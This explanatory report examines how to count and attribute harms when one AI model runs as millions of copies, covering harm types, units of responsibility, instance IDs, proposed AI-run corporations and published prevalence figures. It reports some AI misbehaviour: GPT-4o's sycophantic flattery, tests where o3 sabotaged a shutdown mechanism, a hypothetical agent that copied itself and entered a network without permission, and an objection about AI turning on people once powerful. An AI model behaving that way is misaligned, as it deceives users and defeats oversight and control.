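# Measuring and assigning responsibility for aggregate harms from many parallel deployments of one AI system

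## What changes when one AI system runs as millions of copies

The aggregate harm of an AI system is the combined harm from all its uses, whether or not any single use does noticeable damage. It needs separate treatment because a company can run millions of copies of one trained system at once. A chatbot might give dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations. A tester who holds ten thousand conversations with it has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. If its copies hold a hundred million conversations a day at the same error rate, they will give dangerous advice about a hundred times a day.

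A hundred million conversations a day is a realistic number. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, handled about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or a hundred million conversations if the average one has 25 messages. ChatGPT's user base has grown since then, and OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

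The arithmetic has a standard form. A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so the same question can draw a refusal ninety-nine times and dangerous instructions the hundredth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the *elicitation probability* of a query as the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. If $n$ queries arrive, with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, and each gets a single answer, the probability of at least one bad answer is

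$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If every $p_i$ is one in a million and each conversation is one query, the formula gives a 1% chance of at least one bad answer in ten thousand conversations, 63% in a million and more than 99.99% in ten million. The expected number of bad answers is the sum of the $p_i$.

In practice the $p_i$ are far from equal. "Once in a million" could mean that every user runs the same tiny risk, or that one user in ten thousand asks a question with a 1% chance of a dangerous answer. The expected total is the same, but in the second case the risk falls on far fewer users. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the largest probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a query without changing its meaning can change the probability of a harmful answer, so a measurement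 on one query is a poor guide to the system. The rate in the hypothetical is therefore an average over what people ask, and the same chatbot could have a different rate with different users.

### Models, instances and deployments

A *model* is a trained AI system, identified by its *weights*, the fixed numbers that determine how it responds to an input. An *instance* is one running copy of a model with its own conversation or task. A *deployment* is a product or service that runs a model with one set of instructions and tools, usually as many instances. If a tutoring app, a bank's help desk and a programming tool all use the same model, they are three deployments, and each may have thousands of instances running at once.

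Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a comment reproduced by Willison (2024) that every server loads the same model file from a frozen master copy and that nothing alters the file while it runs. Copying a model is also cheap compared with training it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the vast cost of training over millions of instances, which gives them a strong reason to run one model everywhere.

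A single conversation can move between chips in different places, so an instance is not tied to one machine. It is also unclear whether each instance is a separate actor. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask whether a Claude agent and the seventeen copies it has started are one agent or eighteen.

The *developer* trains and supplies the model. The *deployer* builds it into a product or uses it on others. Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave makes the same distinction. Anthropic trains the model, "operators" accept the company's usage policies and build products on the model, and users talk to those products. One party can hold more than one role, as when a programmer builds an app and is its only user, or when a developer runs its own chatbot. An AI can also hold a role. When an instance of Claude directs other instances as subagents, it acts as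 their operator or user.

Unlike a million human workers, a million instances of one model have the same weights and so the same dispositions. If every instance is given the same instructions, earlier conversation and question, each has the same probability of giving the dangerous answer, which is called the elicitation probability. Their actual answers may still differ because the choice of words is random. A second medical opinion is worth having because doctors from different medical schools have, to some extent, different blind spots, but a second instance brings no separate training or experience to the question.

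A change to a model's weights changes how every instance running on them tends to behave. The best-known case is from April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users by flattering them, endorsing their doubts and feeding their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

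OpenAI was both developer and deployer here, so it could change both the deployment and the model. On Sunday it changed the deployment without altering the weights, and on Monday it replaced the model. A company that only builds on someone else's model can usually make only the first kind of change. Updates also don't reach every copy, because a business running its own downloaded copy of a model keeps the old weights until it chooses to replace them.

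The fault had also got through a trial. The few users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no release test aimed at sycophancy, so a larger trial with the same measures might well have missed the fault too. The fault in the hypothetical was different because it was rare, and a small sample missed it by bad luck.

Instances with the same weights can behave differently because each sees different inputs and keeps its own context, which includes the deployer's instructions, the available documents and tools, and what the user has typed so far. Some products also carry memory from one chat to the next. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. So the same model can be harmless for most of its users and harmful for a few.

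### Summed, correlated and interaction harm

*Summed harm* is the total of the harms that individual instances cause. In the medical chatbot case, for example, each victim followed bad advice from a private conversation and would have been hurt just as badly if no one else had been harmed.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, for signs that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, value judgments not really their own, or actions they might regret. The most common severe sign, a potential for distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. If the rate were one in two thousand, a hundred million conversations would include 50,000 with that potential. Sharma and colleagues measured potential for harm because a transcript seldom shows what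 the user went on to believe or do, so the 50,000 would not be a count of people harmed.

*Correlated harm* is aggregate harm whose size or distribution depends on instances failing on the same occasions or against the same people. For example, three employers might each use a program to screen job applicants, and a thousand qualified people might apply to all three. Each program wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten, for a total of 300 wrongful rejections. If the programs err independently, about one person in the thousand is rejected by all three. If the employers all run the same model under the same instructions, and its decision depends only on the application, about a hundred people are. Both cases produce the same number of errors, and an audit of any one employer would find no difference between them. Real deployments are less uniform. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)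 points out that the consequences of a weakness shared by many applications depend on each one's local safeguards. The number of people rejected by all three employers would therefore usually be between one and a hundred.

*Interaction harm* arises only because the effects of instances combine or the instances respond to one another. For example, a navigation assistant might send five thousand drivers off a crowded motorway and down the same side road. The advice is sound for any one driver, since the road is empty when each of them asks, but the road jams when all five thousand take it.

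Instances can also affect one another directly when one works on another's output. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how many factual questions about the original it could still answer. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Spread evenly, that is about five percentage points per rewrite, a loss that someone reading only one rewrite might miss. The overall decline may be just the sum of these small losses. Checking for *emergence*, meaning a harmful property that the chain has but its individual steps lack, would require a separate test.

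One event can cause more than one kind of harm. The GPT-4o update did summed harm if it pushed separate people towards separate bad decisions. Any such harm was also correlated, because the change reached ChatGPT users everywhere within two days, and friends or relatives who might have steadied one another could have been hearing the same flattery. The definitions also allow the same update to cause interaction harm. If a quarrelling couple consulted separate chats and each was told that their anger was justified, the two replies together might end the relationship even if neither would alone. This example is hypothetical, and OpenAI described no such case.

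Each type of harm requires different evidence. A good count of cases is enough to establish summed harm. Establishing correlated harm also requires knowing whether the same people appear in several counts. Establishing interaction harm also requires knowing what would have happened without the other instances.

### Many people adding a little, and one design acting many times

Moral philosophy and law have a familiar case of large harm from tiny contributions, in which a million drivers pollute a city's air. Each driver chose a car and a journey for private reasons, and none could have made the air noticeably cleaner by staying at home. A government that wants to reduce the harm has to change the conduct of many people.

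A single chat with a faulty model, like a single car journey, adds very little to the total harm. But one company chose the training, the tests and the release date behind all of those chats. It cannot argue, as a driver can, that acting differently would have made no difference, because its one decision altered the behaviour of every instance. The remedy also differs, in that OpenAI finished undoing the rollout about five days after it began and did not have to persuade its users of anything.

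When many people judge separately, some guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. Copies of one AI system tend to err in the same direction, so less of their error cancels. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies AI agents trading in simulated financial markets, predicts that the risk the agents share persists however many of them join. It also finds that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Counting distinct models can therefore overstate the number of independent contributors.

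Copies of one AI model act less independently than human drivers do, but the difference is one of degree. Drivers see the same advertisements and respond to the same fuel prices, while copies of a model get instructions from many deployers and questions from millions of users. A closer comparison may be a line of cars with a weak brake, where one design fails in many places. That comparison is also imperfect, because an engineer can usually reproduce a weak brake on a test track, whereas a chatbot's fault may appear only with one deployer's instructions and one user's wording.

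### How much harm, and who answers for it

Anyone investigating a harm of this sort has to determine how much harm there was and who is responsible for it. The two questions cannot be answered separately, because a mistake about the amount can put the blame on the wrong party.

Suppose investigators find 100 cases of dangerous advice in 100 million conversations, spread over a hundred deployments. That is one in a million, which suggests a flaw in the model, for which the developer would be responsible. The investigators then find that 90 of the cases came from one deployment with a million conversations, whose deployer had told the chatbot never to refer anyone to a doctor. The rate is 90 in a million there and about one in ten million elsewhere. The total hasn't changed, but suspicion now falls mostly on that deployer, though the developer may still have to explain why the model followed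 the instruction. Or suppose all 100 people were injured by following the advice, but 40 would have found and followed the same advice on a website. The chatbot then added 60 injuries, and dividing responsibility for 100 would assign every party the wrong amount.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) formally describes how responsibility depends on causation. It argues that assigning responsibility requires breaking an observed harm into the causal contributions of the system's components, then mapping each contribution to the party that bears it. The result is a table with a number between 0 and 1 for each combination of party, harmful event and dimension of responsibility. Any error in the causal account carries over into these numbers. Without good records, the table can still list the parties involved, but only records of what caused what can support the numbers.

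An investigator first has to determine which unit acted, then count the harm across all deployments and subtract the harm that would have happened anyway. The next steps are to measure how far the copies failed together, test whether the harm arose from their interaction, and then ask whether the behavior of individual instances is enough to explain it. The investigator can assign moral and legal responsibility only after these steps.

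## Deciding which unit acted

A harmful reply from a chatbot has several causes. The model's weights made it possible, and the deployer's instructions and the user's messages made it more or less likely. An investigator could truthfully name the model, the deployment or the single conversation as the AI responsible, but the useful answer is usually the unit where a change would have prevented this reply and others like it. That unit determines which other cases to count and who could have made the change.

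### Six candidate units

| Unit | What it can explain | What someone can correct there | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | A fault that appears in every deployment | The developer can retrain the model | The fault recurs when a tester asks the question without any deployer's instructions |
| A model version (one dated release) | A fault that begins or ends with an update | The developer can restore an earlier release | Version numbers in logs, and reruns on the releases before and after |
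| A model with its instructions and tools | A fault in one deployment only | The deployer can rewrite the instructions or remove a tool | The stored instructions, and reruns with and without them |
| A single instance | A fault that depends on one user's messages, files or saved memory | The deployer can end the conversation or clear the memory | The full transcript |
| A group of cooperating instances | An outcome that no instance produced alone | Whoever runs the group can change how instances share and check work | Messages between instances, and records of which instance started which |
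| The deployer's product | Harm that depends on who uses the product and what happens to its output | The deployer can add a warning, an age limit or a human check | Design records, user data and complaints |

The weights and the version need separate rows because a version can introduce a fault or inherit one. The GPT-4o flattery came in with one version, so OpenAI could fix it by restoring the earlier release. A factual error about a drug, learned in the original training, could persist through a dozen releases, and restoring the previous one wouldn't fix it.

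The product is a broader unit than the model with its instructions and tools. A dosage assistant for nurses and one for the general public could run the same model under the same instructions and still cause different amounts of harm, because a nurse is more likely than a member of the public to notice a wrong dose.

A product's name is poor evidence of which model it runs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats ChatGPT running GPT-4 and ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 as different systems. It also points out that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, the document that describes a system's tests and risks. Some services switch models mid-conversation, so a good log records the version for every reply.

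What counts as one instance also depends partly on definition. Chan and colleagues count a regenerated answer as a new instance, because the two branches of the chat can then develop separately. If a user presses "regenerate" nine times and one of the ten answers is dangerous, their definition gives one bad instance in ten, while counting whole chats would give one bad chat out of one.

### One harmful reply in three products

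Suppose a health-information app, a pharmacy's help desk and a companion app all run the same version of one model. Each gives a user the same reply, that it is safe to stop taking their tablets today without seeing a doctor. The health app's user asked about drug A, and the other two users asked about drug B. Stopping either drug suddenly is dangerous.

An investigator can rerun each recorded exchange a thousand times, then repeat the test with parts of the record removed. The hypothetical results below give the number of dangerous replies per thousand runs.

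| Product | As recorded | Without the deployer's instructions | Without the earlier conversation | Question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health app | 304 | 297 | 311 | 302 |
| Pharmacy help desk | 296 | 2 | 305 | 1 |
| Companion app | 309 | 301 | 3 | 2 |

For the health app, removing any part of the input makes little difference, so the fault is in the weights. Reruns on earlier releases would show whether the fault is new. The pharmacy had instructed its chatbot to settle medication questions itself so that fewer customers would phone the pharmacist. When the investigator removes those instructions, the dangerous reply almost disappears. On the companion app, the user had spent two hundred messages arguing that doctors were poisoning him, and the model gives ordinary advice without them.

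A reply would often have more than one cause. If it needs both the deployer's instructions and a long conversation, removing either one prevents it, so both are causes. The weights are also a cause in all three products, because another model might not have followed the pharmacy's instruction, or might have given a safe reply even after the two hundred messages. The investigator can test this by running the same records on other developers' models. If those models rarely give the dangerous reply, this model's developer could probably have prevented it too. Reruns can identify which changes would have prevented the reply, but not who had a duty to make them.

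The count depends heavily on the choice of unit. Suppose that in a year, users of all the products running this version ask about stopping drug A in 200,000 conversations and about stopping drug B in 400,000, 5,000 of them at the pharmacy. If each question carries the same 30% risk as the recorded one, the fault in the weights produces about 60,000 dangerous replies and the pharmacy's instructions produce about 1,500. The companion app's conversation may account for only one, unless other users have argued with the app in the same way.

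An investigator who blamed the weights for the pharmacy's reply would apply the 30% rate to all 400,000 conversations about drug B and estimate 120,000 dangerous replies instead of about 1,500. The developer would then be the main defendant for a fault that the pharmacy could fix by deleting a sentence. The opposite mistake is to blame the health app for its reply. The investigator would then count only the app's users and pursue a deployer who may have done nothing unusual, while other products kept giving the same advice about drug A.

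### What identifiers and logs can trace

To rerun an exchange, an investigator needs the model version, its settings, the deployer's instructions, the whole conversation, and any documents or tool results that the model received. If the developer has deleted the old weights, nobody can rerun the exchange. The investigator also has to connect a harmful act, such as a phone call or a bank transfer, to the right set of records.

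Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance an ID, much as an aircraft has a tail number that leads to its maintenance history. The ID would contain one code for the system and another for the instance. It would link to the system card, past incidents, and the IDs of any "ancestor" instances that created this one or "descendants" that it created. A bank or telephone company would receive the ID with each request from the AI.

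In one of Chan and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a user sets up an agent to run a telephone scam. The agent creates sub-agents, possibly through several deployers, and each sub-agent calls different victims. The telephone company stores the sub-agent's ID with the record of each call. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from the calls to the sub-agents, then to the original agent and its user. Without the links, the calls might look like the work of many unrelated instances. Chan and colleagues accept that the police might find the same user through internet addresses, so an ID might only save time here.

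An ID is good evidence only if nobody altered it in transit, its claimed issuer issued it, and it belongs to the instance that presented it. Digital signatures and encrypted connections can give some assurance of this. If they fail, an attacker could send spam under someone else's ID, and an innocent user could be accused. Chan and colleagues therefore say that IDs should probably not be the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation.

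Even a secure system would have gaps. A user can break the link to an ancestor by copying the text of one chat into a new one. People who run a model on their own computers have no deployer to issue an ID. When one company builds on another's model, the end user gets the original ID only if the company in the middle passes it on. A deployer could find some of the missing links by comparing the inputs to a user's separate chats, but Chan and colleagues think such an invasive measure may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

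IDs also show which instance acted, but not why. In the tablets example, they would lead to three instances of one model, so the weights could appear to be at fault in all three cases, and only the reruns distinguish the cases.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem of identifying AI agents into two parts. *Thin identity* ties an AI's action to a human principal, the person or company behind it. *Thick identity* separates AI agents from one another as lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agent itself.

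One paper introduces the problem with a story set in 2030. A user taps "Yes" when the Claude app offers to speed up the home internet connection. The Claude agent creates seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service running on GPT-7, small Qwen agents probe nearby routers, and Alexa coordinates the work. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The records show that an AI calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the routes, but nobody admits to running it. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and MeshBoost, a network-mapping service they had consulted, claims its AIs only relay what users provide.

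The name in the records does not determine who should be the defendant. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a criminal might have used GPT-7 to hijack home networks while fifteen Qwen agents set a trap for an innocent Claude. Or there might be no criminal, and a subagent may have assumed that the routers were open to the public. The same entry fits both explanations, and in neither did Anthropic tell its model to break into anything. With thin identity, investigators would at least know the right person to question.

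Arbel and colleagues argue that this won't be enough. The person behind an agent may be dead, bankrupt or abroad. Even a careful owner can't foresee or watch everything an agent does, since the point of using one is to hand over decisions. They compare punishing only the owner to punishing only the shop after a shop worker commits murder. They argue that an agent that pursues goals will respond to penalties whether or not it is conscious, so the law can influence it directly by threatening what it needs to reach those goals.

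A penalty has to fall on the right unit. One example involves identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and sign her property over to Betty, and only punishing both will deter them. The twins' goals therefore determine whether the law should treat them as two agents, as in the first case, or as one, as in the second.

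Finding the equivalent boundaries among AIs is difficult. Seventeen copies may share one goal or each have a different one, models from different companies can work as a team, and an agent's weights and instructions may change while it runs. Observers have to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Several models resisted more when the prompt added that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models' concern for themselves extends to their copies. The evidence is weak, because the added words also make the shutdown sound more dramatic, which alone might change the response.

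### What a language model's "self" might be

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews and adds to philosophers' answers to the question of what an AI's goals belong to. On their account, David Chalmers rejects the model because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently from one context to another. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because a conversation can move between chips and one chip handles many conversations at once. Much of the literature therefore favours the *virtual instance*, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever the hardware. Chalmers prefers the *thread*, which continues even if the service switches models partway through.

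Jonathan Birch doubts that any individual lasts through a conversation, because he thinks only the transcript and similar weights connect one processing step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word) and retrieves them at later steps. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these links, from 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers to 100 earlier positions, which is far more than the transcript alone contains. But the model computed the stored results from the transcript, so running the same transcript through the same weights would recreate them, apart from small numerical differences. Investigators therefore don't need the links to be in the log.

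Beckmann and Butlin also suggest that the individual might be a *persona*, a character that the model adopts within one conversation or across many. They cite experiments in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gave it a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated contexts. If such a persona caused harm in several products, an investigator might see many different faults that had one source in the weights.

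An AI's account of itself is not a reliable guide. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) examines chatbot replies in which "I" refers to different things. When a chatbot discusses how the current conversation might improve it, "I" must mean something that outlasts the conversation, because any retraining happens later. When it mentions an earlier remark, "I" means something within the conversation. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trains models on five different referents for "I", including the weights, the instance and the model family, to study whether their behaviour changes. If developers can choose what "I" refers to, a statement such as "I didn't do that" is poor evidence of which unit acted.

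These theories matter for thick identity, because a penalty works only if it reaches whatever has the goals. The reruns in the tablets example do not depend on any of the theories.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues try to avoid the philosophical problem by proposing an "algorithmic corporation" (A-corp), a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities and would normally risk only the value of their stake.

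An AI manager would hold a master digital key and could issue limited permissions to other AIs. In the network story, one Claude instance might have permission to inspect the settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. Banks and other businesses would check each permission against a public registry. If something went wrong, investigators could establish thin identity by tracing the permission back to the master key, then to the A-corp and its owner.

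Thick identity is supposed to follow from the A-corp's need for money. An agent needs resources to pursue any goal, especially computing power, since it cannot run without it. The A-corp holds those resources and a court can take them away, so the AIs in charge have a reason to avoid liability and to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A Claude instance told to book a flight to Istanbul would not give full control to a copy told to book one to Copenhagen, though it might let the copy compare taxi prices.

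Arbel and colleagues rely on selection to deal with mistakes. If an A-corp's manager shares the master key with an AI whose goals conflict with its own, each will rush to spend the money on its own project, and the A-corp will run out of funds to pay for computing power. Over time, the A-corps that survive should be the ones whose AIs pursue a coherent set of goals. Legal authorities would not need to know how many AIs each one contained.

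The selection argument gives more reason to expect surviving A-corps to be coherent than to expect them to be harmless. An A-corp that harms people without being caught keeps its money and may outcompete a more careful rival. Small harms spread over a million people are easy to miss, and few victims would sue over them, so selection could favour A-corps that cause them.

A fault shared by many A-corps would also be hard to correct in this way. Suppose ten thousand A-corps run the same faulty model and each does $50 of damage. The total is $500,000, but no A-corp loses enough to fail, and another running the same model could replace any that did. Arbel and colleagues would still hold developers liable for negligently creating a harmful system. But the registry they describe lists owners, keys and permissions, and investigators would also need the model version to see that the cases had a common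 cause.

Arbel and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that they treat AIs as people. They reply that their argument requires only goal-directed behaviour, not feelings. The second is that an AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to turn on people, and that an A-corp would help it collect the resources to do so. They reply that courts could see and seize those resources, and that other A-corps would have an interest in defending the legal order. This reply works only while the courts and the other A-corps are stronger than the AI. The third objection is that A-corps would take over the economy. They reply that the profits of automation will go to someone in any case, and that voters can tax and restrict A-corps.

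They mention two further problems without replying to either separately. First, an AI might escape liability by switching identities, although they suggest in a footnote that registration and capital costs would discourage AIs from setting up a new A-corp for every instance. The second problem is a single catastrophic harm. An A-corp with $1 million in assets can't pay for a $1 billion accident, and it stands to lose the same $1 million whether the accident costs $1 million or $1 billion.

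Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and some businesses would rather not know who their customers are. They would eventually require AI agents that act in public to work through registered A-corps, and require businesses to check their credentials.

The A-corp also depends on having a human owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) consider an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell when the owner is out of reach. They argue that society can assign legal responsibilities to such an AI without deciding whether it is conscious, provided it is "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, contact it and impose consequences on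 it. A court might then seize its funds or "arrest" its core software. Unlike a ship, however, an AI can keep running as identical copies elsewhere, so the court would still have to decide which copies belonged to the agent it wanted to stop.

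## Counting harm across all deployments

Once an investigator knows which unit acted, the next task is to estimate how often the harmful event happened in every deployment that includes it. Nobody can read a hundred million conversations a day, so the total has to come from a sample. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Define the event closely enough that two people reading the same conversation would usually agree on whether it happened.
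2. Choose the denominator, which could be messages, conversations, users or user-weeks (one user active in one week).
3. Draw a random sample from each deployment.
4. Classify every item in the sample, usually with another AI model because the sample is too large for people to read.
5. Correct for the classifier's mistakes, using a smaller set that people have labelled by hand.
6. Multiply each deployment's rate by its exposure, meaning how many messages, conversations or users it had.
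7. Report a range as well as a single figure.

If deployment $d$ has exposure $N_d$ and corrected rate $r_d$, the total is $\sum_d N_d r_d$. Suppose a coding tool has 95 million conversations a day, one in a million of them harmful, and a companion app running the same model has 5 million, one in ten thousand of them harmful. The total is 95 plus 500, or 595 harmful conversations a day. An investigator who sampled only the companion app and applied its rate to all 100 million conversations would report 10,000.

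### Choosing the denominator

Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations in one week, with twenty chatbot replies in each, and one person receives ten dangerous replies in a single conversation. The rate is one in 1,000 users, one in 10,000 conversations or one in 20,000 replies. All three are correct, but the rate per user is the most useful for estimating how many people were exposed, and the rate per reply for estimating how often the model goes wrong.

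Some events span more than one conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which one conversation contains subtle signs of harmful intent and a later one contains a request that would look ordinary without those signs. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time could miss both.

### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless ones that it does not flag. Suppose 100 in a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

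| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The classifier flags about 1,090 conversations, and only one in twelve of them is harmful. An investigator who reported the flags as cases would overstate the harm elevenfold. The standard correction, where $f$ is the share flagged, is

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{f-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

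With $f = 0.00109$, this gives 0.0001, or the original 100 conversations.

The correction works only if the investigator knows the specificity very precisely. The same 1,090 flags would imply about 650 harmful conversations at a specificity of 99.95%, but none at 99.89%, because false alarms alone would account for all of them. Hand-labelling 10,000 harmless conversations would not give enough precision. The labellers would expect about ten false alarms, and ten is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

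Having people read all 1,090 flagged conversations would be better, because it removes the false alarms directly. The ten missed cases are harder to find because they are spread among almost a million unflagged conversations. A random sample of 10,000 of those would have about a 90% chance of containing no missed cases.

Sampling also adds uncertainty. If the million conversations were a random sample from 100 million, a perfect classifier would give an estimate of 10,000 harmful conversations, with a 95% range of roughly 8,100 to 12,200. The range should be wider if a few users account for many of the cases. A sample with no cases also needs a range, because finding none in 10,000 conversations is compatible with a rate of up to about three in 10,000, or 30,000 in 100 million.

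### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The best-known counts of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. The post gives rates but no user total. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* supplies the total, citing an announcement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that ChatGPT had reached 800 million weekly users. The last column is each rate multiplied by that total.

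| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The suicide-related user rate covers explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

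Gizmodo added the three categories and reported nearly three million people. But OpenAI notes that some users appear in more than one category, so the number of different people could be anywhere from 1.2 million to just under 3 million. A weekly count also doesn't give a yearly one. If 0.15% of 800 million users show signs of suicidal planning every week, a year contains about 62 million such user-weeks. Those could be the same 1.2 million people every week or 62 million different people, and the published rate doesn't show which.

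These figures measure *prevalence*, meaning how often a sign appears, whatever its cause. OpenAI says that emotional distress is universal in human societies, and a person may well have been suicidal before opening ChatGPT. Some of the 1.2 million may have received good advice and called a helpline. To work out from prevalence how much harm the chatbot caused, an investigator would need to know what would have happened to the same people without it.

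The post also doesn't give enough information to count bad replies, because it omits the rate of bad replies in real conversations before the October update. OpenAI estimates that the update reduced undesired replies by 65% to 80% in the three categories. A 65% reduction would leave 3.5% of replies in suicide-related conversations bad if 10% had been bad before, but only 0.35% if 1% had been.

OpenAI's published test scores are easy to mistake for the rate of bad replies in actual use. On more than 1,000 difficult self-harm and suicide conversations, OpenAI's automated graders scored the new model at 91% compliant, up from 77%. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to helplines 9% of the time. But the test covers more than helpline referrals, and OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns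 that error rates on its tests "are not representative of average production traffic". The data therefore don't support applying the 9% to 1.2 million users to estimate 108,000 failures a week.

Classifier error could change the prevalence figures substantially. OpenAI says it had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but it doesn't publish the system's sensitivity or specificity. If the system wrongly flagged one unaffected user in a thousand, false alarms would come to about 0.1% of users, more than the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania. Either the system was more specific than that or OpenAI subtracted false alarms, but OpenAI doesn't say which in its post. It warns that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods and users change.

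Clinicians also disagree about what counts as a bad reply. When they rated the same replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so even a perfect count would depend on whose judgment OpenAI used.

OpenAI's later posts contain newer user totals and test results, but no revised rates. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. At the old rate of 0.15%, that would mean 1.35 million people showing signs of suicidal planning each week, but the rate may have changed as new people joined. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long self-harm conversations, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Those conversations were simulated, so the scores are weak evidence of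 how many real users received a bad reply.

### Severity and subject in the Claude.ai study

Sharma and colleagues published more of their method. Their 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations came from 12 to 19 December 2025. They first used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to remove conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. They then used a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales.

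The first scale measures the potential for distorted beliefs. The rating is mild if the AI doesn't correct a mistaken statistic, moderate if it endorses a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or invents information. The other two scales measure how far users hand over their moral judgments and their personal decisions.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or 76,000 in 100 million. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues treat vulnerability as a factor that may make harm more likely, so these conversations shouldn't be counted as harms.

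The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential on at least one scale, as did about 5% of those about society and culture or about health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. The average for Claude.ai would therefore be a poor estimate for a relationship-coaching app or a programming tool, even if both ran the same Claude model.

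Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of actual distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (95% range 0.045% to 0.052%) and of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. They found no signs of actual distorted moral judgments. They consider these rates likely lower bounds, because someone who regrets following advice may never go back and tell the chatbot.

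The narrow ranges cover sampling error but not mistakes by the classifiers. In a validation test, Haiku kept almost 90% of conversations rated moderate or severe on any scale, including the scales for vulnerability and similar factors. If Haiku missed a tenth of the severe distorted-belief cases and Opus made no mistakes, the true rate would be about 0.084% instead of 0.076%, which is outside the sampling-error range of roughly 0.072% to 0.080%.

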